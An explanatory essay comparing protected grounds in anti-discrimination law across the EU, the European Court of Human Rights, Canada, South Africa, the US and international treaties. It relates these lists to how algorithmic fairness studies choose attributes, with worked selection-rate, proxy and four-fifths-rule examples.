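# Protected characteristics in law around the world and the choice of attributes in algorithmic fairness research

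## Protected grounds, discrimination and measured fairness

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, public authorities and some others from treating people worse because of certain characteristics, such as race, sex or disability. Most countries have such laws, but the characteristics they list differ widely. Algorithmic fairness research is a much younger field, mostly within computer science. Researchers test whether computer models used to sort job applications, grant loans or estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending give worse results to some groups than to others. They also have to choose which characteristics to examine, and most have examined only race and sex.

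The law forbids treating people worse because of certain characteristics, called *protected grounds*. The British Equality Act of 2010, for example, names nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Plenty of unfairness falls outside such a list. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) describes a lender whose model rejects an applicant because she uses an Android phone rather than an Apple one. The phone may well correlate with her income, and many people would call the rejection unfair, since it penalises her for what she spent on a phone. It is still lawful in Britain, because neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected ground. British courts cannot add them because the list is closed, but some other countries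 have open lists, which end in words such as "or other status" and let courts recognise more grounds. The law also covers only some relationships, so people may lawfully choose friends of only one religion.

Grounds are legal categories, whereas a dataset contains variables. An *attribute* is a variable that records some characteristic of a person, whether or not any law protects that characteristic. The brand of a person's phone, for example, is an attribute that corresponds to no protected ground. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to keep ground and attribute apart, because the variable for a ground may be missing or inferred from other data. In a file of CVs, the attribute for sex could be a box that applicants ticked or a guess from their first names. Two researchers who both report results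 "by sex" may therefore have measured different things.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

A café owner refuses to hire a woman as a waiter because she is a woman. This is *direct discrimination*, because he treats her less favourably on a protected ground than he treats, or would treat, someone else in a comparable situation. The *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* (2018), a guide for lawyers from the EU's rights agency (FRA) and the Council of Europe, gives a simple test of causation, which here is whether she would have been treated better if she were a man. EU law does not require a rejected applicant. In the *Feryn* case of 2008, an employer had publicly said that it would not recruit people of a certain ethnic origin, and the EU's Court of Justice found that the statement itself was direct discrimination because it was likely to deter such people from applying.

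Suppose instead that the owner gladly hires women but promotes only full-time staff. The rule is the same for everybody, but if most part-time staff are women, it holds back women far more than men. That is *indirect discrimination* unless the owner can justify the rule. EU directives define the concept as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. To be justified, the rule must serve a legitimate aim and be an appropriate and necessary way of serving it. Because the definition says "would put", as Grazioso and colleagues note, a court can find indirect discrimination before the harm has happened, so a test of a model that nobody has yet used can bear on the legal question.

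A neutral rule can still disadvantage women, as a Spanish pension rule that came before the Court of Justice in 2012 shows. Spain required 15 years of contributions for a pension and counted part-time work in proportion to the hours. Isabel Elbal Moreno had worked four hours a week for 18 years, and FRA and Council of Europe report that she would have needed 100 years of work on her contract to qualify. The rule did not mention sex, but most part-time workers in Spain were women, and the court held that EU law did not allow the rule.

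Lawyers in the United States call the corresponding concepts *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, also calls disparate impact "adverse impact". Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how disparate impact applies to hiring tools that use AI. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.) In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff first shows that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question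 for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

The American terms are only rough equivalents of the European ones. Sargeant and Magnusson stress that direct discrimination in Britain is a much wider concept than American disparate treatment because it requires no hostile motive, whereas intention matters in disparate treatment cases. They think computer scientists have underestimated the British concept because they mostly read American law.

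### What a fairness study measures

A fairness study measures some aspects of discrimination. The researcher chooses one or more attributes, uses them to divide people into groups, and compares how the model treats each group. *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, a survey of the field by Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), puts the choice of groups first and describes two ways to make it. Some tools take the groups as given, while others form them from people who share one or more attributes. The statistic that the researcher compares across groups, such as the share of each group that gets a job interview, is called a *group fairness measure*.

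A hypothetical model selects applicants for interview from 100 women and 100 men. In each group, 50 are qualified. The model selects 30 women, of whom 25 are qualified, and 50 men, of whom 40 are qualified.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Selected | 30 | 50 |
| Selected and qualified | 25 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the qualified whom the model selects | 50% | 80% |
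| Share of the selected who are qualified | 83% | 80% |

The most common measure is the selection rate, which is 30% for women and 50% for men. Researchers call equal selection rates *statistical parity* or *demographic parity*. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.6. In the United States, the EEOC generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, under its 1978 guidelines on employee selection (EEOC, 2024). To meet this *four-fifths rule*, the model would have had to select 40 women. The agency plans to withdraw the guidelines, though the statute behind them would stay in force.

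The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If the model had selected three women out of ten and five men out of ten, the ratio would again be 0.6, but an employer who picked eight of those twenty applicants at random would get a gap at least that wide about two times in three. With a hundred applicants in each group, random selection would produce a gap at least as wide as the one in the table less than once in a hundred draws.

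Other thresholds can give different results for the same numbers. Ferrer and colleagues describe the *Castaneda* rule, named after a US Supreme Court case on jury selection. Under this rule, the number of people selected from the protected group may not be more than three standard deviations below the number expected from a random draw. A random draw of 80 names from these 200 would include 40 women on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The model selected 30 women, about 2.9 standard deviations below that average, so it narrowly passes this rule, although it fails the four-fifths rule. The European Union has set no strict threshold.

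Unlike the selection rate, the next measure in the table takes account of who could do the job. Among qualified applicants, the model selects 50% of the women and 80% of the men. Equality on this measure is called *equal opportunity*. An employer might explain a low selection rate for women by saying that fewer of them were qualified, but that would not explain a gap among qualified applicants. Calculating this measure requires knowing which rejected applicants were qualified, which employers seldom know, whereas the selection rate requires only the list of applicants, the list of those selected, and each applicant's protected attribute.

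The last row points the other way, since 83% of the women the model selects are qualified, against 80% of the men. An employer who reported only this measure could truthfully say that selection means about the same for either sex. A well-known dispute about criminal justice software in the United States involved a similar conflict between measures. ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. As Grazioso and colleagues explain, both statements can be true, because when the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with equal predictive value will generally have unequal error rates, and vice versa. Mathematics does not settle which measure fits the decision,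 so somebody has to choose.

A gap on any of these measures does not amount to a finding of discrimination either. In the EU, such a gap may allow a court to presume discrimination, and the employer then has to prove that there was none. The court still has to decide whether the disadvantage is "particular" and whether the employer can justify it. Ferrer and colleagues make a similar point using a model that favours young applicants, where the ratio of young to old among those hired cannot show whether the job justified the preference.

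### Why deleting the attribute does not remove its influence

An employer who deletes the column for sex from the table will seldom stop the model from using that information, because other columns carry much of it. A *proxy* is a variable that stands in for an attribute because the two are correlated. Ferrer and colleagues mention residential area, which can stand in for ethnicity where neighbourhoods differ in ethnic make-up, and weightlifting ability, which correlates strongly with sex.

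Career breaks would do the same in a file of CVs. Suppose that 60 of the 100 women have a long break in their employment history, and 20 of the 100 men. Suppose also that the employer trained the model on its own past decisions, in which managers had often passed over women. The model has no column for sex, but it finds that people with career breaks rarely got an interview, and it learns to mark breaks down. It now selects 10% of applicants with a break and 60% of those without one, and treats women and men within each category exactly alike. The arithmetic runs as follows:

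- Women: 10% of 60 is 6, and 60% of 40 is 24, which makes 30.
- Men: 10% of 20 is 2, and 60% of 80 is 48, which makes 50.

These selection rates match those in the first table, and the model that produced them has never processed anyone's sex. Deleting career breaks as well might narrow the gap, but a CV contains many other hints of the applicant's sex, such as part-time posts, hobbies or the name of a girls' school.

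Fairness studies often compare only people who are alike in some respect that seems a legitimate reason for different results, such as qualifications. In the same example, if the employer persuades the researcher that career breaks are such a reason, the researcher will compare women and men with breaks (10% each), and women and men without them (60% each), and will report no disparity. Grazioso and colleagues warn of this problem. They regard the decision that a variable is legitimate as a value judgement, close to the justification that a court would examine in a case of indirect discrimination.

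Scholars disagree about whether discrimination by proxy is direct or indirect. Grazioso and colleagues argue that algorithms typically discriminate through proxies, so the relevant doctrine is mainly indirect discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson object that some proxies match a protected ground exactly, and that British and EU courts treat their use as direct discrimination. Pregnancy is one such proxy for sex. Marriage was one for sexual orientation while same-sex couples could not marry. In 2013 the Court of Justice found direct discrimination where a French bank had refused an employee in a same-sex civil partnership the benefits it gave to staff who married. The two positions can be reconciled. Career breaks, which many men also have, fall under indirect discrimination, as does most of the information in a CV. But an employer who removes sex from its data may still discriminate directly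 if its algorithm uses an exact proxy.

Deleting the column from the employer's records altogether would also prevent anyone from calculating the gap between 30% and 50%, though the gap would remain. The researcher needs each applicant's sex to fill in the table, even if the model does not need it as an input.

This is already true of most characteristics. The 200 applicants also differed in age, religion, disability and family background, and a study that compares only women with men would produce the same table whether the model selected 40 of the 100 oldest applicants or four. The American guidelines show how an official choice of attributes can limit what people see. They call on employers to keep records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups, but they do not apply to duties under the laws on age and disability. Fairness results cover only the attributes that someone chose to measure.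 Researchers therefore have to decide how to choose attributes and how much to rely on legal lists, which differ between countries.

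## How a characteristic gets onto a legal list

Legal lists differ in length and in whether they are open, meaning that judges may add to them, or closed. Some courts with open lists have developed a test that a new ground must pass. Canadian lawyers call a ground that passes Canada's test an *analogous ground* because it resembles the ones already listed.

Body weight, which few discrimination laws name, shows what difference the design makes. Karsten Kaltoft was obese throughout the roughly 15 years he worked as a childminder for the Danish municipality of Billund. The municipality helped pay for a year of fitness training, but he regained the weight he lost, and in 2010 his manager made several unexpected visits to ask about his weight. When the number of children in the area fell that year, he was the only childminder to lose his job. Both sides agreed that his obesity came up at a meeting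 about the dismissal but disagreed about how far it had influenced the decision. His union sued, and the Danish court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU law forbids discrimination against obese workers.

### Closed lists: sickness and obesity in EU law

Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to pass laws against discrimination on six grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Every member state's government must agree to such a law. The article does not itself prohibit discrimination. The laws passed under it, called directives, bind employers once the member states have put them into national law.

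Lobbying did much to bring about the six grounds. Milner recounts in *EU Equality Law* that the EU's discrimination law covered only nationality and sex until 1999. A campaign called the Starting Line Group, formed in 1991, won the support of more than 400 organisations for a directive against racism. The European Commission was reluctant, so the campaigners pressed for a change to the treaty instead, and the governments agreed to an article that covered much more than race.

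The Court of Justice first refused to add to the list in a case about sickness. A Spanish catering company dismissed Sonia Chacón Navas after she had been on sick leave for eight months. The company admitted that the dismissal was unlawful and offered compensation, but she wanted her job back, and Spanish law entitled her to it only if the dismissal was discriminatory. In *Sonia Chacón Navas v Eurest Colectividades SA* (2006), the court held that sickness is not the same as disability, which must be likely to hinder a person's working life for a long time. It also refused to treat sickness as a separate ground, because the employment directive's list is exhaustive and judges may not extend it by analogy.

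Kaltoft lost on the same point in *Fag og Arbejde (FOA) v Kommunernes Landsforening (KL)* (2014), where the Court of Justice held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination against obese workers. It added that the Council, where the governments vote, could not use Article 19 to create one, because the article does not mention obesity. Judges therefore cannot add to the EU's list, and legislators cannot either without a treaty change or some other legal basis.

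The law can still protect an unlisted characteristic if it falls under a listed one. Obesity, for example, may count as a disability if it causes a long-term impairment, such as limited mobility, that hinders someone at work. The court held that it does not matter whether the person contributed to the condition. But an employer who dismisses a worker without such an impairment out of dislike for fat people may not be breaking the law.

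The EU also has an open list in Article 21 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bans discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race and more than a dozen others, including genetic features, property and birth. According to the official explanations, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *Article 21*, the article binds EU institutions, binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, and does not widen the power in Article 19. Since no EU law dealt with obesity at work, the court found that the Charter did not apply to Kaltoft's dismissal either.

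Member states can protect more characteristics than the directives require. Danish law, for example, already covered political affiliation and social origin when Billund dismissed Kaltoft, but it did not cover weight.

### Open lists: "other status"

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race, religion, property, birth "or other status". It applies only to the enjoyment of other Convention rights, such as respect for family life. Complaints under it go to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU. Under the basic test in the Court's *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a status is an identifiable, objective or personal characteristic that distinguishes people or groups from one another.

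The European Court of Human Rights has accepted many characteristics that the Convention's text does not list, including age, disability, sexual orientation, HIV status, being a prisoner, military rank, place of residence, membership of the Freemasons and having worked for the KGB. In *Moraru v. Romania* (2022), a woman complained that the authorities had kept her out of the admission process for military medicine because of her height and weight, and the court accepted body size as a status. The EU's Court of Justice had refused to add that characteristic as a ground in 2014.

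The court does reject some claims at this stage. It has held that neither the type and length of an employment contract nor having an account with a state bank is a status. Its decisions are hard to predict. In 1999 it decided that prisoners whose parole rules depended on the type of their offence had no distinct status, but in 2010 it accepted that a prisoner serving more than fifteen years did.

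Because this court accepts so many grounds, it has to distinguish between them in another way, and it does so by requiring a stronger justification for unequal treatment on some grounds than on others. Gerards (2007), in *The Grounds of Discrimination*, calls the grounds that receive the strictest review "suspect", a term from American law, and illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, Russian police turned a Chechen lawyer back at a checkpoint because of his ethnic origin, forcing him to make a 300-kilometre detour. The court held that nothing could justify a difference in treatment based decisively on ethnic origin. In the second, British landlords challenged a law that let long-term tenants buy their houses cheaply, which most disadvantaged the owners of less valuable property. The court gave the government wide discretion and ruled against the landlords.

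Whether the text lists a characteristic therefore matters less than one might expect. Article 14 lists property but not sexual orientation, yet the court gives weak protection against discrimination based on property and treats discrimination against gay people as seriously as racial discrimination. Gerards adds that the ground is only one factor in how strictly the court reviews a distinction. The court may review a distinction by income strictly if it affects the right to vote, and may review one by sex less strictly in social security.

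Lawyers disagree about whether open or closed lists are better. Milner quotes the legal scholar Mark Bell, who says that a long list can implicitly devalue whatever it omits, but that being named is a valuable affirmation for a less established ground such as sexual orientation. Bell also reports the complaint that a fully open guarantee is an "empty vessel" because its content keeps shifting. An open list is not always more generous, since Quebec's closed charter names more grounds than Canada's open one.

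### Open lists with a test: Canada and South Africa

Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees equality "without discrimination and, in particular, without discrimination based on" race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age or disability. The words "in particular" leave room for other grounds. Mark Andrews, a British lawyer living permanently in British Columbia, met every requirement for practising law there except Canadian citizenship. In *Andrews v Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in his favour. It held that section 15 also covers grounds analogous to those listed, and that citizenship is one because non-citizens are a vulnerable minority with little political power.

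Ten years later, in *Corbiere v Canada*, the court gave a more exact test. A federal law allowed members of an Indigenous band to vote in its elections only if they lived on the reserve. The majority reasoned that the listed grounds are all personal characteristics that often serve as a basis for stereotyped decisions, and that people cannot change, or could change only with unacceptable harm to their identity. Living away from the reserve met this test, though an ordinary Canadian's choice of town would not, because band members often had little choice about where they lived and the law treated those living elsewhere as less than full members of their community. The court also held that a ground, once recognised, stays recognised in later cases, although a claimant must still show that the particular law discriminates.

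South Africa's Constitutional Court puts dignity in the place that Canada's court gives to immutability. Its leading case, *Harksen v Lane* (1997), concerned a woman whose husband had gone bankrupt. Under the Insolvency Act her own property passed to the officials handling his estate until she could prove that it was hers. The court set out its questions in order:

1. Does the law treat categories of people differently? If so, the difference must have a rational connection to a legitimate government purpose.
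2. Does the difference amount to discrimination? It does if it rests on a listed ground. If it rests on another ground, that ground must concern characteristics with the potential to impair people's fundamental dignity, or to affect them in a comparably serious way.
3. Is the discrimination unfair? The court presumes so for a listed ground. For an unlisted one, the person complaining has to prove it, chiefly by showing its impact on people in her position.
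4. If it is unfair, can the state still justify it under the constitution's general clause on limiting rights?

Marital status was not yet on the constitutional list. The court accepted being the spouse of a bankrupt person as a new ground of discrimination, but Harksen lost her case because the majority found the discrimination fair. In the majority's view, the law had a reasonable purpose and inconvenienced spouses without attacking their dignity.

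South Africa's Equality Act of 2000 put a similar test into legislation that also binds private parties, although a separate statute governs most employment. Besides the grounds it lists, the Act prohibits discrimination on any other ground if that discrimination causes or perpetuates systemic disadvantage, undermines human dignity, or seriously harms the equal enjoyment of rights in a way comparable to discrimination on a listed ground.

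Kaltoft could have argued in Canada that years of failed attempts to lose weight showed that his weight was beyond his control, and in South Africa that his manager's questions about it were demeaning. The EU's closed list allowed neither argument. A fairness researcher can copy a closed list into a study plan but cannot write out an open list in full. Where courts have a test for recognising new characteristics, the researcher can at least apply it to the attributes in the dataset and judge which of them a court might accept.

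### Levels of scrutiny in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution doesn't list protected characteristics. It forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and the Supreme Court has used those words to develop its own ranking of grounds. A law that classifies people by race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is very hard to show. A law that classifies by sex must be substantially related to an important objective. Nearly all other classifications need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, a test that governments usually pass.

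The court declined to move poverty up this ranking in *San Antonio Independent School District v Rodriguez* (1973). Texas paid for schools partly through local property taxes. Edgewood, a poor district in San Antonio, taxed property at a higher rate than its rich neighbour Alamo Heights, yet had $356 to spend on each pupil, compared with $594 in Alamo Heights. Parents argued that this was discrimination by wealth. By five votes to four, the court held that residents of poor districts were not a suspect class. They were too diverse to form a clear group, since not all of them were poor, and nobody had shown the history of deliberate mistreatment or the political powerlessness that would call for special protection. The children also had not lost schooling altogether. The tax system therefore only had to be rational, and the court upheld it.

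The court also gave age little constitutional protection. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v Murgia* (1976), it upheld compulsory retirement for state police officers at 50, reasoning that old age is a stage of life everyone can expect to reach. But Congress had banned age discrimination in employment nine years earlier. The constitutional ranking applies to governments, while private employers must follow statutes with their own closed lists, so a characteristic with little constitutional protection can still be protected by statute.

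Differences in wording explain only part of this variation. *Equality's Guardians* (Petersen, 2025) compares 18 jurisdictions to explain why courts differ so much when they apply similarly worded equality guarantees. Much depends on what judges think the protection is for.

### Four reasons for protecting a ground

Judges and scholars usually give one of four reasons for protecting a characteristic: a person cannot change it, it reflects a fundamental choice, it identifies a disadvantaged group, or it has nothing to do with merit. No single reason applies to every commonly protected characteristic.

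| | Cannot be changed | Fundamental choice | Marks a disadvantaged group | Irrelevant to merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | No | Sometimes, among both young and old | Often, but less so in physical jobs |
| Religion | No | Yes | Depends on the religion and the country | Usually, but not for clergy |
| Pregnancy | Not easily | Often | Yes, as part of the disadvantage of women | Usually |
| Wealth | Varies | No | Yes, for the poor | For most jobs, but not for loans |

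Immutability is appealing as a criterion because nobody should suffer for something they did not choose and cannot change, but Wachter (2022) describes problems with it in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*. People can convert to another religion or avoid pregnancy, but it would be outrageous for an employer to require either. Conversely, nobody can change their age, but most people are glad that the law bars children from factory work. Wachter also cites the legal philosopher Patrick Shin, who notes that people cannot change their star sign or, he thinks, their gift for mathematics, and that an employer who selects on either does not discriminate in the legal sense.

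A test that also protects fundamental choices covers religion and pregnancy. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned this way in *Jurčić v. Croatia* (2021), about a woman who started a job ten days after fertility treatment. The authorities denied her insurance cover because they believed the treatment had made her unfit to start work and the job was therefore fictitious. The court objected that this amounted to telling her not to seek work while she might become pregnant. It counted the refusal as sex discrimination because only women can be treated this way, so pregnancy did not need a separate place on the list. The US Supreme Court had reasoned the other way in 1974, when it held that a benefit scheme excluding pregnancy merely separated pregnant women from everyone else. Congress later added pregnancy to employment law.

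Someone still has to decide which choices are fundamental. Following a religion clearly counts, but keeping a dog probably doesn't. Immigration status is harder to classify. The European court protects it but accepts weaker justifications for unequal treatment because migration involves some choice. Wealth is hard to protect either as a fixed trait or as a fundamental choice. Few people choose to be poor, but poverty is not fixed in the way ancestry is, and courts can point to people who have escaped it.

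The best argument for listing wealth is group disadvantage, since being poor is a disadvantage by definition. A South African court accepted this argument in 2018, when it held that the distribution of police officers in the Western Cape discriminated unfairly on the grounds of race and poverty. The judges in *Rodriguez* also looked for a disadvantaged group but did not find one, so the same reasoning can lead to opposite results. The two leading cases under "property" in the European Court of Human Rights' guide concern landowners whose land was controlled by local hunting associations. Disadvantage also doesn't explain why most laws protect men as well as women, and the majority religion as well as minorities.

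The remaining explanation is that laws protect characteristics that have no bearing on merit, but this cannot produce a fixed list because relevance depends on the job. Religion is irrelevant when an employer rejects a good accountant for being Hindu, but Wachter mentions a Catholic hospice that turns away a non-Catholic applicant as a case many people would accept. The European court upheld an age limit of 35 for recruits to a Spanish police force because the work was physically demanding. Many irrelevant characteristics are also missing from every list. For example, no legislature has protected shoe size, though it has no bearing on accountancy. Wachter points out that there is no general right to a decision on merit.

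### Khaitan's theory and its critics

The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan combines several of these reasons in *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015). He argues that a protected ground meets two conditions. First, it sorts people into groups, at least one of which is much more likely than another to suffer pervasive, lasting and substantial disadvantage. Second, it should not affect how well a person's life goes, either because the person cannot change it or because it is a valuable choice. Wachter quotes him as saying that the purpose of discrimination law is to reduce and eventually eliminate such disadvantage between groups.

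Shoe size and star signs fail the first condition because no group suffers lasting disadvantage on account of them. Religion meets the second condition because it is a valuable choice, and race meets it because it is an immutable trait. The theory also explains why men can sue for sex discrimination. Sex qualifies as a ground because women are worse off, but the protection then covers everyone.

Suppose an employer in a mostly Protestant town rejects a woman for being Protestant. Protestants there suffer no lasting disadvantage, so on Khaitan's account the law protects her as a by-product of protecting others. Many people would object that the employer has wronged her in her own right. The philosopher Sophia Moreau's theory fits this intuition better. She argues that discrimination takes away a person's freedom to decide how to live without having to treat traits such as race or religion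 as drawbacks. Khaitan's defenders can reply that he is explaining the purpose of discrimination law as a whole, and that a law may serve that purpose by giving rights to people outside the groups it mainly aims to help.

Poverty is a harder case for his theory. The poor clearly meet the first condition, so he has to either exclude them on the second, by arguing that poverty is changeable, or accept that most of the world's lists have a large gap. A gap seems more plausible, since a child born into a poor family has no more control over that than over her sex.

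Wachter raises a different problem for theories centred on disadvantage between groups. A model may reject applicants because of how they move a mouse or which websites they visit. She calls these people an *algorithmic group*. They have no shared history of oppression and may not know that they belong to a group, so they could hardly prove lasting disadvantage. She thinks the law should protect them anyway and proposes a theory, artificial immutability, to justify it.

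## Grounds in human rights treaties and in the employment laws of 193 countries

Governments have also jointly agreed on lists of grounds in regional and global human rights documents. Six well-known ones are the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Arab Charter on Human Rights, and the Human Rights Declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The three charters bind the states or institutions that have accepted them. The three declarations are not treaties, but the UN's two human rights covenants of 1966 include the Universal Declaration's list and bind the countries that ratify them.

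### Six international lists

The table compares the articles on discrimination in the six documents. Where a document words a ground differently, the cell gives that wording. A dash means the article does not name the ground.

| Ground | Universal Declaration (1948) | American Declaration (1948) | African Charter (1981) | EU Charter (2000) | Arab Charter (2004) | ASEAN Declaration (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
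| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Ethnic origin | – | – | Ethnic group | Yes | – | – |
| National origin | Yes | – | Yes | National minority; nationality | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gender |
| Language | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Creed | Yes | Religion or belief | Religious belief | Yes |
| Political or other opinion | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Opinion, thought | Yes |
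| Social origin | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Property | Yes | – | Fortune | Yes | Wealth | Economic status |
| Birth | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Genetic features | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Words that leave the list open | "other status" | "any other factor" | "other status" | "any ground such as" | None | "other status" |

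All six lists name race, sex or gender, language and religion, the only four grounds in the UN Charter of 1945. Five name property or wealth, so poverty is covered in more of these lists than age or disability, though courts have often given it little protection. Only the EU Charter names sexual orientation.

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) includes a similar table to compare legal lists with the attributes in fairness datasets. The column headed "UN Charter" actually gives the Universal Declaration's list. The table also wrongly matches ethnic origin to the Declaration's wording about the territory to which a person belongs. That wording refers to the territory's political status, for example as a colony, not to ethnicity.

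A more serious problem is that the table has no row for catch-all phrases. Simson and colleagues included only characteristics that the texts mention explicitly, which is understandable, since nobody can look up "other status" in a dataset. But as a result, a blank cell can mean either that a treaty doesn't cover a characteristic or that a catch-all phrase might cover it. For example, someone treated worse because of her age could argue that age is "any other factor" under the American Declaration, but the Arab Charter's article has no such phrase. The American Declaration still looks much narrower in the table, because it names four grounds and the Arab Charter names a dozen.

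A table of named grounds leaves out open-ended phrases such as "or other status", which can make a narrower list look broader. The 1994 version of the Arab Charter ended its list with that phrase. The 2004 revision dropped it and added disability, but the table would show only the addition. The same table also sets these documents beside American lending law and EU hiring law without showing that the lists in those laws are closed.

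What a catch-all phrase covers depends on who interprets it. The UN's covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which 171 countries have ratified, uses the Universal Declaration's list, which includes "other status" but does not name sexual orientation. In 2016 the UN committee that monitors the covenant advised that it still requires states to ban workplace discrimination based on sexual orientation, gender identity or intersex status. Weistroffer, Raub and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Progress in Workplace Protections*, found that only 71 countries explicitly banned any form of workplace discrimination based on sexual orientation in 2023. Most of the countries that ratified the covenant have therefore not written the committee's interpretation into their employment laws.

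### Counting employment laws

Employers usually have to follow national law rather than international declarations. The broadest comparison of national employment laws comes from the WORLD Policy Analysis Center, a research group at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Legislative approaches to nondiscrimination at work*, by Heymann, Bose and colleagues, describes the center's first count, which covered private employment in all 193 UN member states as of August 2016. For each country, two researchers independently read the full text of the laws and answered the same questions about 13 groups. They compared their answers and took disagreements to the rest of the team.

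A country counts as giving "some protection" if its law bans workplace discrimination against a group, either in general or in at least one area such as hiring, pay or dismissal. The next table shows the share of countries that met this standard. The 2023 figures come from the WORLD Policy Analysis Center's *WORLD Workplace Discrimination Laws 2023* (2023), and the 2024 figures from its *WORLD Workplace Gender Discrimination Laws 2024* (2024). For several grounds, the 2024 release gives only the number of countries that protect both that ground and gender. Those figures are minimums, because other countries might protect the ground but not gender.

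| Ground | August 2016 | May 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| Disability | 79% | 85% | At least 83% |
| Religion | 77% | 82% | At least 84% |
| Race or ethnicity | 76% | 80% | At least 83% |
| Pregnancy | No separate figure | 80% | 81% |
| Political affiliation | 63% | 67% | No figure |
| Age | 60% | 65% | At least 68% |
| Social class | 60% | 63% | At least 65% |
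| Marital status | 49% | 60% | 60% |
| Having children | 38% | 52% for mothers, 48% for fathers | 52% for mothers, 48% for fathers |
| Foreign national origin | 38% | 49% | At least 51% |
| Migrant status | 38% | 45% | At least 47% |
| Sexual orientation | 32% | 37% | No figure |
| Gender identity | 10% | 21% | No figure |

Disability and religion appear in slightly more countries' employment laws than race does, but Simson and colleagues found that fairness researchers seldom study disability or religion. The table does not include language, which all six international documents name. Heymann and colleagues left it out because many jobs require a particular language.

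Some of the growth since 2016 comes from changes in the researchers' coding rather than from new laws. In the first count, 20 countries protected gender identity in 2016. Weistroffer and colleagues found 41 in 2023, of which 17 had legislated since 2016, so the revised figure for 2016 must be 24 countries, or 12%. The increase from 2023 to 2024 is also hard to interpret. In the 2024 release, 160 countries protect both race and gender, but in the 2023 release only 155 protect race at all. The documentation for the 2024 release gives its cut-off as January 2024 in one place and May 2023 in another, so it is unclear how many of the extra countries passed new laws.

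The categories are also broad. "Social class" covers laws that mention caste, social origin, economic status or the disadvantaged. A country that bans discrimination based on social origin therefore counts as protecting class, even if its courts would not apply the ban to someone who has recently become poor.

A country can also have "some protection" without banning gender discrimination in every area of work. In 2016, only 23% of countries explicitly banned it in all five areas the researchers checked (hiring, pay, promotion or demotion, dismissal and harassment). Hiring matters most for a model that ranks job applicants. In May 2023, according to the WORLD Policy Analysis Center, 74% of countries specifically banned gender discrimination in hiring, and another 15% had a general workplace ban that would cover it. The remaining 22 countries had no ban on gender discrimination in hiring,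 compared with 13 that had no ban of any kind on gender discrimination at work.

### Differences by income and region

For most grounds, rich and poor countries offered similar protection in 2016. Heymann and colleagues take this as evidence that banning discrimination depends more on political will than on money. But a few grounds differed sharply. Low-income countries were more likely than high-income ones to offer some protection for social class (71% vs. 35%) and political affiliation (77% vs. 51%), but less likely to do so for sexual orientation (6% vs. 58%).

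The WORLD Policy Analysis Center's *Multiple and Intersectional Forms of Discrimination* has the latest figures by income, for 2021. That year, 7% of low-income and 62% of high-income countries protected sexual orientation. The available figures for class count only countries that also protect gender, which were 77% of middle-income and 40% of high-income countries. The gap had not closed, though the low-income figures are based on few countries. There were only 31 low-income countries in 2016, so 6% means two countries, and countries move between income groups over time.

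One likely explanation is that legislators copied different models. The International Labour Organization's 1958 convention on discrimination at work lists race, colour, sex, religion, political opinion, national extraction and social origin, but not disability, age or sexual orientation. The EU can legislate on six grounds, which include those last three but not political opinion or social origin. The grounds more common in poorer countries thus match the older list, and several of those more common in richer countries match the EU's. The regional figures only partly fit this explanation. In sub-Saharan Africa, 81% of countries protected class in 2016 and 17% protected sexual orientation, as one would expect if they had followed the convention. But 66% of countries in Europe and Central Asia also protected class, perhaps because the region includes many non-EU countries and because EU members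 may add grounds of their own.

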